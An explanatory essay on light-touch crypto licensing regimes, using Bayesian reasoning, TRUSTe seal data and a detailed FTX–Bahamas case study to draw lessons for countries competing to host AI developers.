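# Light-touch crypto licensing and its lessons for countries competing to host AI developers

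## What a license tells the public, and why countries compete to grant them

Between 2017 and 2026, several small and mid-sized jurisdictions, including Malta, Estonia and The Bahamas, wrote licensing rules to attract companies that trade and store crypto-assets such as Bitcoin. This is a hub strategy, a government plan to draw in an industry through favorable law, tax, infrastructure or official endorsement. Companies came, but some turned out to be fraudulent or insolvent, including FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022 while one of its subsidiaries held a Bahamian license. Governments now compete for AI developers and their data centers by offering special laws, registries, badges and exemptions.

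A license is an official permission to carry on a business. The public may also read it as a sign that the business is sound, which is a much bigger claim. (Some laws speak of "registration" instead, but a customer who sees an official number at the foot of a website is unlikely to notice the difference.)

A crypto exchange is a company that lets customers buy, sell and usually store crypto-assets. Most exchanges keep customers' coins in wallets that the exchange controls, so a customer's balance is an entry in the company's books and a claim against the company. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level and typically sells access to them over the internet. A dangerous model can hurt people who never dealt with its developer, whereas a bad exchange mostly hurts its own customers.

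### From application to revocation

Licensing is most developed in banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets out the international standard. The would-be bank first submits an application disclosing its owners, managers, business plan and projected finances. The licensing authority then identifies the real owners and the source of their money, requires minimum capital, and applies a "fit and proper" test to directors and senior managers, covering their skills and anything in their record that would disqualify them. It also checks whether the structure of the wider group would hinder later supervision.

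Once a company has a license, it comes under continuing supervision and must keep meeting the criteria for entry. The supervisor is the public body that checks license holders, and it often grants the licenses too. It can question the company's board and staff, read its records, and look into its parent companies and affiliates. If it finds unsafe practices, it can order corrections, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, revoke the license.

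Two other rules in the standard matter for countries trying to become hubs. Under the first, the law should reserve the word "bank" for licensed institutions wherever the public might otherwise be misled. This rule is based on the assumption that people infer safety from official status. Under the second, a banking supervisor must put the safety and soundness of banks above any other duty lawmakers give it. This ranking is meant to settle conflicts like the one a supervisor faces when its government also expects it to attract firms.

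All of this describes prudential supervision, which checks that a firm can meet its obligations and holds its customers' assets safely. Anti-money-laundering supervision instead checks that a firm identifies its customers and reports suspicious transactions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard, has required countries to license or register crypto firms since 2019. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) says the purpose is to stop criminals and their associates from misusing these firms. Authorities must keep criminals out of their ownership and management. That purpose doesn't require anyone to check that a firm still holds its customers' assets, so an exchange could identify every customer and report every suspicious transfer even if it had lent out half of what it owed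 them.

Many early crypto licenses were anti-money-laundering licenses. EU lawmakers first brought exchanges under an anti-money-laundering directive, according to the bloc's banking authority (EBA 2025). A fuller regime for crypto businesses came into force only in December 2024, with the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA).

A license covers the companies, activities and risks that the authority has power to examine, but customers rarely know where that coverage ends. ESMA's *Avoiding Misperceptions* (2025), a statement from the EU's securities regulator, warned that a MiCA license can cast a "halo effect" over unregulated products on the same platform, and that some firms may even use their licensed status in marketing. British members of parliament had the same worry in 2023. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee published government's response to Regulating Crypto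 report* (2023), they wanted the law to treat consumer trading in unbacked crypto as gambling, because calling it a financial service would suggest protection that did not exist. The government disagreed and kept to financial regulation.

### When a license certifies nothing

A license is no evidence that a firm is sound if sound and unsound applicants pass at the same rate. A sound firm is one that has the quality the public cares about, such as holding the assets it owes. If 90% of each group pass, the share of sound firms is the same among license holders as among applicants, so learning that a firm has a license should not change anyone's opinion of whether it is sound.

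Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A certificate should raise a rational person's trust only if

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | unsound).

Suppose a share *u* of the firms applying to a licensing authority are unsound, and the authority approves sound firms at rate *a* and unsound firms at rate *b*. The unsound share of license holders is then *ub* / (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*). If *a* = *b*, this equals *u*, the unsound share of applicants.

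Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are unsound, the same share as in the trade as a whole, and that the licensing check passes 95% of sound firms and 80% of unsound ones. On average, 85.5 sound firms and 8 unsound firms get licenses, so 8.6% of license holders are unsound, barely less than the 10% among applicants. If the check passed only 20% of unsound firms, the share would fall to 2.3%.

If easy entry changes who applies, so that 30 of every 100 applicants are unsound, the lax check passes 24 of the unsound firms and 66.5 of the 70 sound ones. Unsound firms then make up 26.5% of license holders.

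| Unsound firms per 100 applicants | Pass rate, sound firms | Pass rate, unsound firms | Licenses granted | Unsound share of license holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 93.5 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 20% | 87.5 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 90.5 | 26.5% |
| 30 | 95% | 20% | 72.5 | 8.3% |

The lax check still cuts the share of unsound firms in the worse pool from 30% to 26.5%. But a customer who treats the license as a recommendation would do better to pick a firm at random from the whole trade.

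Edelman's inequality shows when a license becomes a bad sign, because a firm's chance of holding one is its chance of applying times its chance of passing. Under the lax check, sound firms are 95/80, or about 1.2, times as likely to pass as unsound firms. The license therefore becomes a bad sign if unsound firms are more than about 1.2 times as likely to apply. Under the strict check, sound firms are 4.75 times as likely to pass, so the license remains a good sign as long as unsound firms are less than 4.75 times as likely to apply.

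The numbers are invented, and a real authority knows neither *u* nor *b*. The calculation also assumes that a firm's soundness does not change. But a firm can be honest when it applies and insolvent two years later, which an entry check cannot catch. Meeting the license requirements may also improve some firms.

### Do weak certificates attract bad firms?

Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people whom the offerer least wants to accept it, as when sick people buy the most health insurance. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, looked for it among the "trust" seals that websites displayed in the 2000s to reassure visitors. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

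Of about half a million popular sites, 924 carried the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known certifier. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were therefore a little over twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, so the inequality fails. The result held after controlling for traffic and type of site, and also when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

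TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine, a rival seal, required membership in a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. That was a lower rate than for the average site, but with only three untrustworthy sites the difference was not statistically significant. The data do show that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem.

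TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version circulated. It replied that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. The second point has some force, since a certifier that improves its members does good even if it filters poorly. The rejection rate is very weak evidence that the seal filters well, because it doesn't show which firms TRUSTe rejected. The strict check in the table turns away 12.5% of its first pool, but an official who rejected one applicant in eight at random would turn away the same share.

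Two better reasons for caution are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed, and that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules dealt mostly with privacy policies. A site could send its users large amounts of unwanted email and still meet TRUSTe's terms for the seal. Edelman's defense is that users took the seal as a general mark of good practice. If so, much of what he measured was the gap between what the seal covered and what users thought it covered, which is also what worries ESMA in crypto.

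Edelman suggests that people go on trusting a seal like this because some users learn slowly and judge it by its earlier holders. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. By his measure, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He had to apply current ratings to past members, so the trend is approximate. Respectable companies founded the program, and later members benefited from their reputation. TRUSTe had little short-run reason to object to untrustworthy members, because the sites it certified paid it fees of up to $7,999 a year. One account that Edelman cites found that TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 user complaints from 2003 on required a member to change anything.

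Strictness limited BBBOnLine's privacy program, which issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants. A licensing authority also has limited capacity, and the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), which advises governments on fighting financial crime, recommends putting quality before quantity so that supervisors can oversee every firm they license.

Websites could operate without a private seal, whereas an exchange generally needs someone's permission. But an exchange that can choose its home country also chooses its examiner, which makes state licenses as open to adverse selection as private seals.

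### The case for becoming a hub

Supporters of hub strategies point out that people trade crypto whether or not their government has a law for it, and that without one they often use a company that no local official can question. OKX, a large exchange based in the Seychelles, let customers trade without identity checks from 2017 to 2022 and served Americans without registering in the US, according to FATF. It pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million. A license at least gives the authorities a name, an address and a set of records. In their view, even an imperfect regime is better than none, and the supervisor can tighten it as it learns.

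Speed is another part of the case. A small state with one legislature and one financial authority can write a law for a new industry in months. The EU adopted MiCA in May 2023 and applied it to exchanges at the end of 2024, years after several small states had passed crypto laws. Supporters argue that someone has to try rules out first, and that a small jurisdiction can correct a mistake quickly.

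Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, a free-market newsletter article, makes the boldest claim, that competition itself improves rules. It compares governments to restaurants: McDonald's serves customers better because it competes with the Burger King across the street, and inspectors have little to do with it. Likewise, the article argues, countries with bad rules lose companies and have to reconsider those rules. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI startups. The term comes from shipping, where owners register ships in other countries to get lighter taxes, regulation and labor law. Four registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong) now hold over half of the world's merchant freight capacity, while the US share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

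The shipping figures are strong evidence that owners move when rules and taxes differ. They don't show whether the ships became safer or the crews better off, which a licensing authority would need to know before copying the model.

### The race to the bottom

American lawyers have argued over the same question for half a century in the case of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate even if they operate elsewhere. Company franchise taxes bring in about a third of the state's revenue, as Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes, so Delaware has good reason to please the managers who, in practice, choose where to incorporate. In 1974 the law professor William Cary described the result as a race for the bottom, in which states compete for revenue by weakening shareholders' control over managers. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in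 a company governed by bad law. Managers who chose such a law would therefore find it expensive to raise capital, and states would end up competing to offer better laws.

Recent departures are consistent with either account. Since leaving became easier in 2022, Tesla and SpaceX have moved their incorporation to Texas, and Dropbox has chosen Nevada. Inference Magazine concludes that a race to the bottom follows wherever firms have a wide choice of jurisdiction. The moves show that firms can leave easily, but people still dispute whether shareholders got worse law as a result.

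Winter's argument works only if the people harmed by bad rules can see the harm and adjust the price they pay. Professional investors perhaps can. The restaurant comparison depends on the same condition, since the person who chooses the burger also eats it. With a crypto license, the exchange chooses the country, but its customers, many of them abroad, bear the losses. They rely on the license because they cannot inspect the firm. A bystander harmed by an AI system has no price to adjust. For licensing, then, the pessimists have the stronger argument, unless something forces the host country to bear part of the harm.

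*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models the incentives as a game with three moves. A government decides whether to regulate what a technology company does on its territory. The company then complies, leaves the market, or evades the rules by moving the activity to a country with lighter ones while still serving customers in the old one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. Evasion is hard for a car maker, whose products have to cross a border where officials can seize them, but easy for a digital service. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the US, where copyright law allows a fair-use defense, and offered the finished service to Europeans.

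Companies that can move between countries can also influence the rules of the country they move to. A company that gains by moving can share the gain with its new host through well-paid jobs or exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light and let other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues class this as regulatory capture. Their example is Ireland, which pitched itself to technology companies as a low-tax, low-regulation base inside the EU and prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives.

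Crypto licensing follows this pattern closely. The EBA found that differing national regimes before MiCA left gaps that some businesses exploited, and that firms with old compliance problems are still operating in the EU. Worldwide, a firm looking for a lenient jurisdiction had many options. Of 138 jurisdictions that assessors had reviewed by April 2025, FATF counted 21% as non-compliant with its crypto standard and another 49% as only partially compliant. Governments can also require a license from foreign firms that serve their residents, but many do not. Of 80 jurisdictions that license the crypto firms established on their territory, 37 also have this requirement.

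The game can end in four ways. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some evasion, as they do in consumer protection, or they may agree to harmonize. One large market's rules may spread because companies prefer to make a single product (Apple put USB-C ports on its new iPhones everywhere after the EU required them). Or each country may insist on its own rules despite the burden on companies, some of which then pull out. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect this last outcome, fragmentation, with occasional cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter. They also see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom. Their model is verbal, its examples illustrate it but don't test it, and it doesn't estimate how often capture occurs. It does show that a host has limited power to exempt companies from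 regulation. The EU's AI Act covers developers whose systems affect the EU market wherever they are based, so no host can waive it for a company that wants European customers.

Large powers face this pressure too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race and deal with any harm later. This belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects all three assumptions. His best evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on a popular public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This shows that rivals were catching up quickly, but not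 that a lead of a few months is worthless, and Abiri accepts that its value depends on what a country could do with the time. His argument that rules don't slow developers enough to matter is weaker, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation.

How much the rules cost developers is also the most important assumption for a small host country, which wants investment and jobs and is not competing to build frontier AI. If a sound developer can comply with good rules at little cost, an exemption is worth little to it, and the offer will appeal most to developers that could not have complied. If compliance is expensive for everyone, the offer will also attract sound firms, especially small ones without a legal department. Estonia issued more than a thousand crypto licenses and attracted both kinds of firm.

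## The Bahamas and FTX

The Bahamas licensed far fewer crypto firms than Estonia, but one of them belonged to FTX, once the world's second-largest crypto exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders more than $11 billion short (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A year later, a New York jury convicted FTX's co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy.

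### The 2020 Act

The Bahamas had a law for digital asset businesses before FTX arrived. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, which already supervised securities firms and investment funds, started work on it in 2018. According to the commission's 2022 policy statement, *The Bahamas' Approach to the Regulation of Digital Asset Businesses*, it hired a consultant, compared the rules of 13 jurisdictions and began a first draft late that year. The Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act took effect on December 14, 2020, and the commission that had drafted it became the supervisor of the firms that registered under it.

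The commission openly wanted to make The Bahamas "an international FinTech hub". The finance minister introduced the bill in parliament, and PAM Insight's *Bahamas introduces digital assets bill* reported that it had been described as "bold". The Bahamas Financial Services Board, which promotes the industry, told local firms in *DARE Legislation Opens The Door For New Industry* (2020) that they could now enjoy "the credibility of being licensed". This pitch relied on the public's habit of treating a license as a recommendation.

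The entry checks looked much like those for a bank. Under the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Bill, 2020* (2020), an applicant filed a business plan with financial projections, its company documents, a list of fees, and a form for every founder, owner, director and officer. The commission judged whether the applicant was "fit and proper" based on its solvency, experience, honesty and reputation, including the reputation of its shareholders. An exchange also had to submit its rulebook for approval, including its rules for listing tokens. *15 FAQs on the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges ('DARE') Act, 2020* (Allen and McWeeney, 2021), a law firm's guide to the Act as passed, adds that an applicant had to show controls against fraud and market abuse, and an ability to meet any solvency standards the regulations might set.

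The Bahamas still had no capital requirement in 2022. Under the policy statement, companies had to satisfy the commission that their boards had met and discussed how much capital would be appropriate. The statement did not restrict firms from trading crypto for their own accounts. When asked about annual obligations, the commission said that registered firms had to file an update form and pay a fee ($15,000 for an exchange), and that more requirements were coming. It aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

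The bill required every registered firm to have "effective arrangements" for protecting customers' assets and money, but it didn't define them. The policy statement said firms should have procedures for segregation, meaning keeping customers' assets apart from the firm's own, and listed more detailed segregation rules among its plans. A company that only stored coins needed a license under another law, but an exchange that stored them as a sideline did not.

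Anti-money-laundering supervision was much more clearly defined. The commission published detailed rules on it in 2022, and a consultant's national assessment that year rated the money-laundering threat from Bahamian crypto firms as low. The commission's plan for on-site examinations listed ten of a stated 11 objectives, covering areas such as governance, staff qualifications, identity checks, transaction records and complaints. None of the ten was to compare what a firm owed its customers with what it held.

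The bill also required the commission to encourage "conditions that facilitate innovation" as well as to supervise, and listed orderly growth and investor protection without ranking them. The Basel Committee's standard for banks puts soundness first to prevent this ambiguity. The commission's capacity was also a worry. It was already responsible for 161 securities firms, 713 investment funds and 340 financial and corporate service providers when Rolle, its executive director, presented the Act to a Cambridge audience in *Overview* (2021).

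### Which FTX did the commission register?

FTX was based in Hong Kong and wanted to move as China cracked down on crypto. It incorporated a Bahamian company, FTX Digital Markets, in July 2021, and the commission approved the company's license to operate that September, according to Attorney General Pinder (2022) in *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*.

The group had more than 100 companies. FTX Trading, incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda, ran the main international exchange and held most customers' accounts. Its subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, held the Bahamian registration. Neither company owned Alameda Research, a trading firm with companies in Delaware and the British Virgin Islands. Alameda bought and sold crypto for its own profit, much of it on FTX. Bankman-Fried controlled all three companies and owned about 90% of Alameda.

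From late 2021, Bankman-Fried and his closest colleagues ran all of this from Nassau, but not all of it came under Bahamian supervision. Under the bill, a firm did crypto business "from within" the country only if it was a legal entity registered or incorporated there. A foreign company could therefore have its executives, servers and trading desk in Nassau and remain outside the law, as long as it did not offer services to Bahamian residents.

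Alameda did not have to register under the Act because it was incorporated outside the Bahamas. A Bahamian company doing the same work would have had to register, because the Act's definition of a digital asset services provider included a firm that "operates as a market maker". Alameda was a market maker on FTX, meaning that it continually offered to buy and sell so that other customers could trade.

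It is also unclear which customers belonged to the Bahamian company, FTX Digital Markets. In May 2022 FTX published new terms of service that named the company as a provider, and its liquidators later argued that FTX's international customers had moved to it. FTX's new management in the US disagreed. The two sides settled in December 2023 without a ruling, so the question was never definitively answered. A license should establish from the first day which customers the licensed company has.

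### How customers' money reached Alameda

Under FTX's terms of service, customers still owned the coins in their accounts. FTX did not treat the coins that way, as emerged from US regulators' complaints in December 2022 and the trial in 2023.

The first way customers' money reached Alameda was through bank transfers. In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of North Dimension, a shell company. FTX credited the customer's account on the exchange and Alameda kept the cash. An internal account recorded the debt, which grew to about $8 billion.

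Alameda could also take customers' coins directly. Ordinary customers who borrowed on FTX had to put up collateral, and if its value fell too far, the software automatically sold it to repay the loan. In July 2019 FTX changed its code to let Alameda's balance fall below zero. When Alameda withdrew more than it had deposited, it took coins that other customers had put in. FTX also exempted Alameda from automatic sales and gave it a credit line that eventually reached $65 billion, according to Gary Wang, the co-founder who wrote much of the code. On the day of the July 2019 change, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's.

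FTX's own token, FTT, made these debts look safe. FTX created it in 2019, gave holders a discount on trading fees, and supported the price by spending part of its revenue on buying tokens back. Alameda received most of the supply for almost nothing, then used FTT as collateral to borrow from outside lenders and on FTX itself.

In the spring and summer of 2022, crypto prices crashed and Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she repaid them with FTX customers' money on Bankman-Fried's instructions. She also prepared seven alternative balance sheets and sent lenders one that hid how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX. Neumeister reports that an appeals court found in 2026 that Bankman-Fried was using FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" while he told customers, investors and regulators that the funds were safe.

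### What an examiner in Nassau could have found

The commission had considerable powers over FTX Digital Markets, the company it registered. It could inspect the business on site, hire a specialist at the firm's expense, demand any information relevant to operations, and suspend the registration without notice to protect the public. It could not demand records from FTX Trading or Alameda in the same way, so the best test of its supervision is what it could have learned by asking FTX Digital Markets.

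The bank accounts were probably the easiest part to check. A registered exchange had to have effective arrangements for customers' money, so an examiner could have asked where a customer's wire transfer went and requested a bank statement, which would have shown the wrong name on the account. If the company had replied that its Antiguan parent handled deposits, the examiner would have learned that the commission had registered an exchange whose cash it could not reach, which alone was a reason to attach conditions.

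Alameda's privileges were harder to find because they were settings in a database. But the bill required an exchange to have adequate systems for settling trades and safeguarding investors' assets. An examiner with some technical help could have asked for a list of every account with a negative balance and every account exempt from automatic sales. FTX's staff could have supplied a false list, but it would have been much harder for them to fool a specialist who ran the query.

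Anyone could see on the public ledger that a few wallets held most of the supply of FTT, FTX's own token. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas had to approve the exchange's listing rules, so it could have asked whether FTX accepted FTT as collateral, and from whom.

Alameda sent the altered balance sheets to private lenders abroad, so no regulatory power over FTX Digital Markets would have uncovered them.

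The commission could have seen signs of at least three parts of the scheme, though not the whole of it. This judgment has the benefit of hindsight, and Bankman-Fried was willing to falsify records. In the end an insider, FTX Digital Markets co-chief executive Ryan Salame, told the commission on November 9, 2022, that customers' assets had gone to Alameda to cover losses, according to a letter the commission later sent to the Bahamian police. By then FTX had stopped paying withdrawals.

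### One owner and one token

A balance sheet that leaked in November 2022 shows how fragile this arrangement was. CoinDesk, a crypto news site, reported that Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets and $8 billion of debts at the end of June, so it was worth $6.6 billion on paper. But about $5.8 billion of the assets was FTT. Without the token, Alameda had about $8.8 billion of assets against the same debts, and a 9% fall in their value would have made it insolvent. The balance sheet may also have made Alameda look healthier than it was, given what Ellison later said about the versions she prepared.

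The market price also overstated the value of Alameda's FTT. Alameda held so much of the supply that selling more than a small part would have driven the price down.

FTT, FTX's own token, was particularly bad collateral for a loan from FTX. Suppose an exchange lends $100 against $150 of its own token. If customers lose confidence in the exchange and the token falls by 80%, as FTT did within days in November 2022, the collateral is worth only $30, and the exchange loses $70 just when it most needs cash. Bitcoin fell by about a quarter in the same week, so $150 of Bitcoin would still have covered the loan. Bankers use the term "wrong-way risk" for collateral that loses value for the same reason the lender needs it.

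Common ownership removed the usual defense against such a loan. An independent exchange would have cut off a customer who owed it billions, because its owners would have borne the loss. Bankman-Fried controlled both the lender and the borrower. If Alameda failed, he would lose both, so he had a strong reason to let it borrow more. An examiner who looked at either company alone would have seen only an exchange with a large customer or a trading firm with a generous lender. To see the problem, regulators needed group supervision, which examines a company together with its parents, affiliates and common owners.

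### The auditors and the welcome

Each auditor also covered only part of the group. Armanino audited FTX's US exchange and Prager Metis audited FTX Trading, and both approved the 2021 accounts. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took over as chief executive, told the bankruptcy court in November 2022 that he knew of no audit of Alameda, the trading firm. The Bahamian commission had to approve the auditor of any firm it registered, but this gave it no say over who audited Alameda.

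In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Prager Metis had not properly assessed whether it was competent to audit FTX. The commission considered the most serious consequence to be the auditors' failure to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting the findings and paid a penalty of $745,000 over the FTX audits. A supervisor that relied on the audited accounts would have been exposed to the same failure.

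FTX was meanwhile spending heavily in the Bahamas. It hired and trained Bahamians and gave to local causes. Reuters found that FTX, its senior executives and Bankman-Fried's parents had bought at least 19 properties there for nearly $121 million. Ray told the court that some of the company's money had been spent on homes in the names of employees and advisers, and that supervisors approved payments by posting emojis in a chat.

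The prime minister, Philip Davis, took part in the groundbreaking for FTX's $60 million headquarters in April 2022. Construction never began, according to Schwartz (2022) in *The Bahamas pulled out all the stops to be a global crypto hub*. After the collapse, the leader of the opposition, Michael Pintard, asked whether politicians had received donations from FTX and how thoroughly the government had vetted the company. Nobody has shown that FTX bought leniency from the commission. But the government had made FTX its best advertisement, and a local crypto entrepreneur told Schwartz that Davis had spent a year presenting the firm as his biggest accomplishment. A small authority would have found it very awkward to suspend that firm in the summer of 2022 over some odd account settings.

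Pinder was indignant at the suggestion that FTX came to escape scrutiny, since plenty of countries had no crypto law. He has a point, but an unregulated country could not have given FTX a license to show investors and other governments. A respected license with few continuing checks is more useful to an unsound firm than no license or a demanding one. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told Schwartz that FTX wanted legal clarity, and that The Bahamas would also have allowed highly leveraged derivatives that the US would not.

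Outside endorsements reinforced the effect. Pinder cited a market-integrity firm that had ranked the country's crypto regime first in the world earlier in 2022, and a US assistant secretary of state who had called it responsible. OKX, which later pleaded guilty in the US, opened a Nassau office that November and named the Act as a key reason.

### The run and the freeze

CoinDesk published its report on November 2. Four days later Binance, FTX's largest rival, announced that it would sell its holdings of FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Pinder spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in withdrawals, but Bankman-Fried put them at about $5 billion on that day alone. FTX stopped paying out withdrawals on November 8. Binance made a non-binding agreement to buy the company and pulled out the next day.

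On November 10 the commission froze the assets of FTX Digital Markets, suspended its registration and asked the Supreme Court of The Bahamas to put it into provisional liquidation. FTX Trading, Alameda and about a hundred affiliates filed for bankruptcy in the US on November 11. The Bahamian company was not among them, so courts in both countries now claimed authority over the same intermingled assets.

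FTX had reopened withdrawals for Bahamian customers on November 10, saying that local regulators wanted it to. Two days later, the commission denied telling it to do so. The commission also ordered the transfer of FTX Digital Markets' crypto to a wallet it controlled. Ray accused the commission of flouting US bankruptcy law. It replied that it had acted under a court order to protect the coins from hackers. That fear was reasonable, since someone had taken hundreds of millions of dollars from FTX's wallets the night before.

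The Securities Commission of The Bahamas valued the coins it took from FTX at more than $3.5 billion at the time of transfer. FTX's new managers valued them at $296 million, most of it in FTT, the exchange's own token.

### Convictions and repayments

Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022, and the country extradited him to the US within days. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Ellison received two years and Salame seven and a half. Wang and Nishad Singh, another executive who testified, avoided prison.

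In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he had applied for a presidential pardon that same week.

FTX's customers have recovered more than people expected in 2022. Those with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119% of their value in February 2025. Customers of the international exchange with larger claims had received 78% by the end of September 2025, with more to come. Bankman-Fried has argued that FTX could therefore have paid everyone. The appeals court held that this didn't matter because the evidence of fraud was so strong.

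The percentages are also misleading because the bankruptcy plan converted coins into dollars at November 2022 prices, which valued one Bitcoin at $16,871. A customer with one Bitcoin therefore received about $20,000 in February 2025, when a Bitcoin cost around $95,000. Some of the money also came from good luck with risky investments. For example, the estate sold a stake in the AI developer Anthropic for about $1.3 billion, after FTX's founders had paid $500 million for it. An exchange is supposed to have its customers' coins on the day they ask for them, regardless of what its other investments are worth two years later.

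### Does the Bahamian defense hold up?

In his address on November 27, 2022, Pinder argued that the commission had been the first regulator in the world to take significant steps against FTX, and that no other country could have moved so fast. He also argued that Bahamian regulation covered only one company in the group, FTX Digital Markets, and did not cover Alameda.

The commission moved quickly. Eight days passed between CoinDesk's story and the freeze, and the Act let the commission apply to a court at once. It may not have been the first regulator to act, however. Cyprus's securities regulator says it asked FTX's company there to suspend operations on November 9. Japan's regulator issued orders to FTX Japan on November 10, which began 14 hours earlier in Tokyo than in Nassau.

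Even a clear win in this race would be weak evidence of good supervision, because a country needs a fast response once its entry checks and inspections have failed. The freeze was worth doing because it stopped more money from leaving, but it came after two days of unpaid withdrawals and years after Alameda had begun to spend customers' money.

The argument about Alameda is legally correct, at least for the period before the collapse. But the commission drafted the law, and it chose a test of incorporation that let a foreign company operate from Nassau without registering, even though the Act's definitions already covered market makers. The commission also did not need authority over Alameda to ask FTX Digital Markets about its biggest counterparty, because a supervisor can always ask a firm who owes it money.

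Pinder's third and best point, made more briefly, was that some of the world's most sophisticated investors had examined FTX and put money in. Sequoia Capital, the Singapore state investor Temasek and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan all wrote off their investments. If they could not detect the fraud, it seems harsh to blame a small Caribbean regulator. But the commission could compel FTX to answer questions, which investors could not do. Investors could also spread their risk over many companies, and the commission's registration of FTX helped to persuade people who had made no inquiries of their own to trust it.

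### FTX's customers under other supervisors

FTX also owned companies in countries with different rules, which allows an unusual comparison. The companies all had the same dishonest controlling owner, and the crisis hit them in the same week.

Japan had learned from two large thefts, at Mt. Gox in 2014 and Coincheck in 2018. Its law required an exchange to put customers' cash in trust and to keep at least 95% of their coins offline, where hackers cannot easily reach them. For any customers' coins kept online, the exchange had to hold an equal amount of its own coins in reserve. An outside auditor checked every year that customers' assets were kept separate from the exchange's own. FTX entered Japan in early 2022 by buying a registered exchange. When FTX collapsed, the Japanese authorities ordered the subsidiary to stop trading and to keep its assets in Japan.

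LedgerX was a US derivatives exchange and clearinghouse that FTX bought in 2021. Its supervisor, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), required it to segregate customers' property and report on its finances. Customers had to back each contract in full, so LedgerX had no loans of the kind that led to Alameda's collapse. It stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept operating, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it in 2023 for about $50 million.

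FTX acquired an investment firm in Cyprus, which gave it a route to customers across the EU. European rules required the firm to keep clients' cash in separate bank accounts. Dubai gave FTX a trial license in July 2022 that let it serve only professional and institutional investors. FTX had not taken on any customers there by November, according to the city's crypto regulator, which then withdrew its approval.

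| FTX company | Main protection for customers | When they could withdraw | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Trading and its Bahamian subsidiary | General duty on the Bahamian company to protect customers' assets | First bankruptcy payments in February 2025 | Dollar value at November 2022 prices; 78% on larger claims by September 2025 |
| FTX Japan | Cash in trust, at least 95% of coins offline, yearly audit of segregation | From February 2023 | Their yen and coins in full |
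| LedgerX (US) | Full collateral, segregation, reports to the CFTC | Throughout | Everything |
| FTX EU (Cyprus) | Cash in separate bank accounts | Withdrawal site opened in March 2023; a new owner was still making repayments in 2025 | Cash balances |
| FTX's Dubai company | Trial license for professional investors only | No customers yet | Nothing at stake |

Japan is the most persuasive case. FTX's customers there held the same kinds of coins, under the same brand, as customers of the main exchange, but got them back two years earlier and in kind. This was possible because Bankman-Fried could not quietly lend out coins that the rules required the exchange to keep in offline wallets in Japan, where an auditor would count them.

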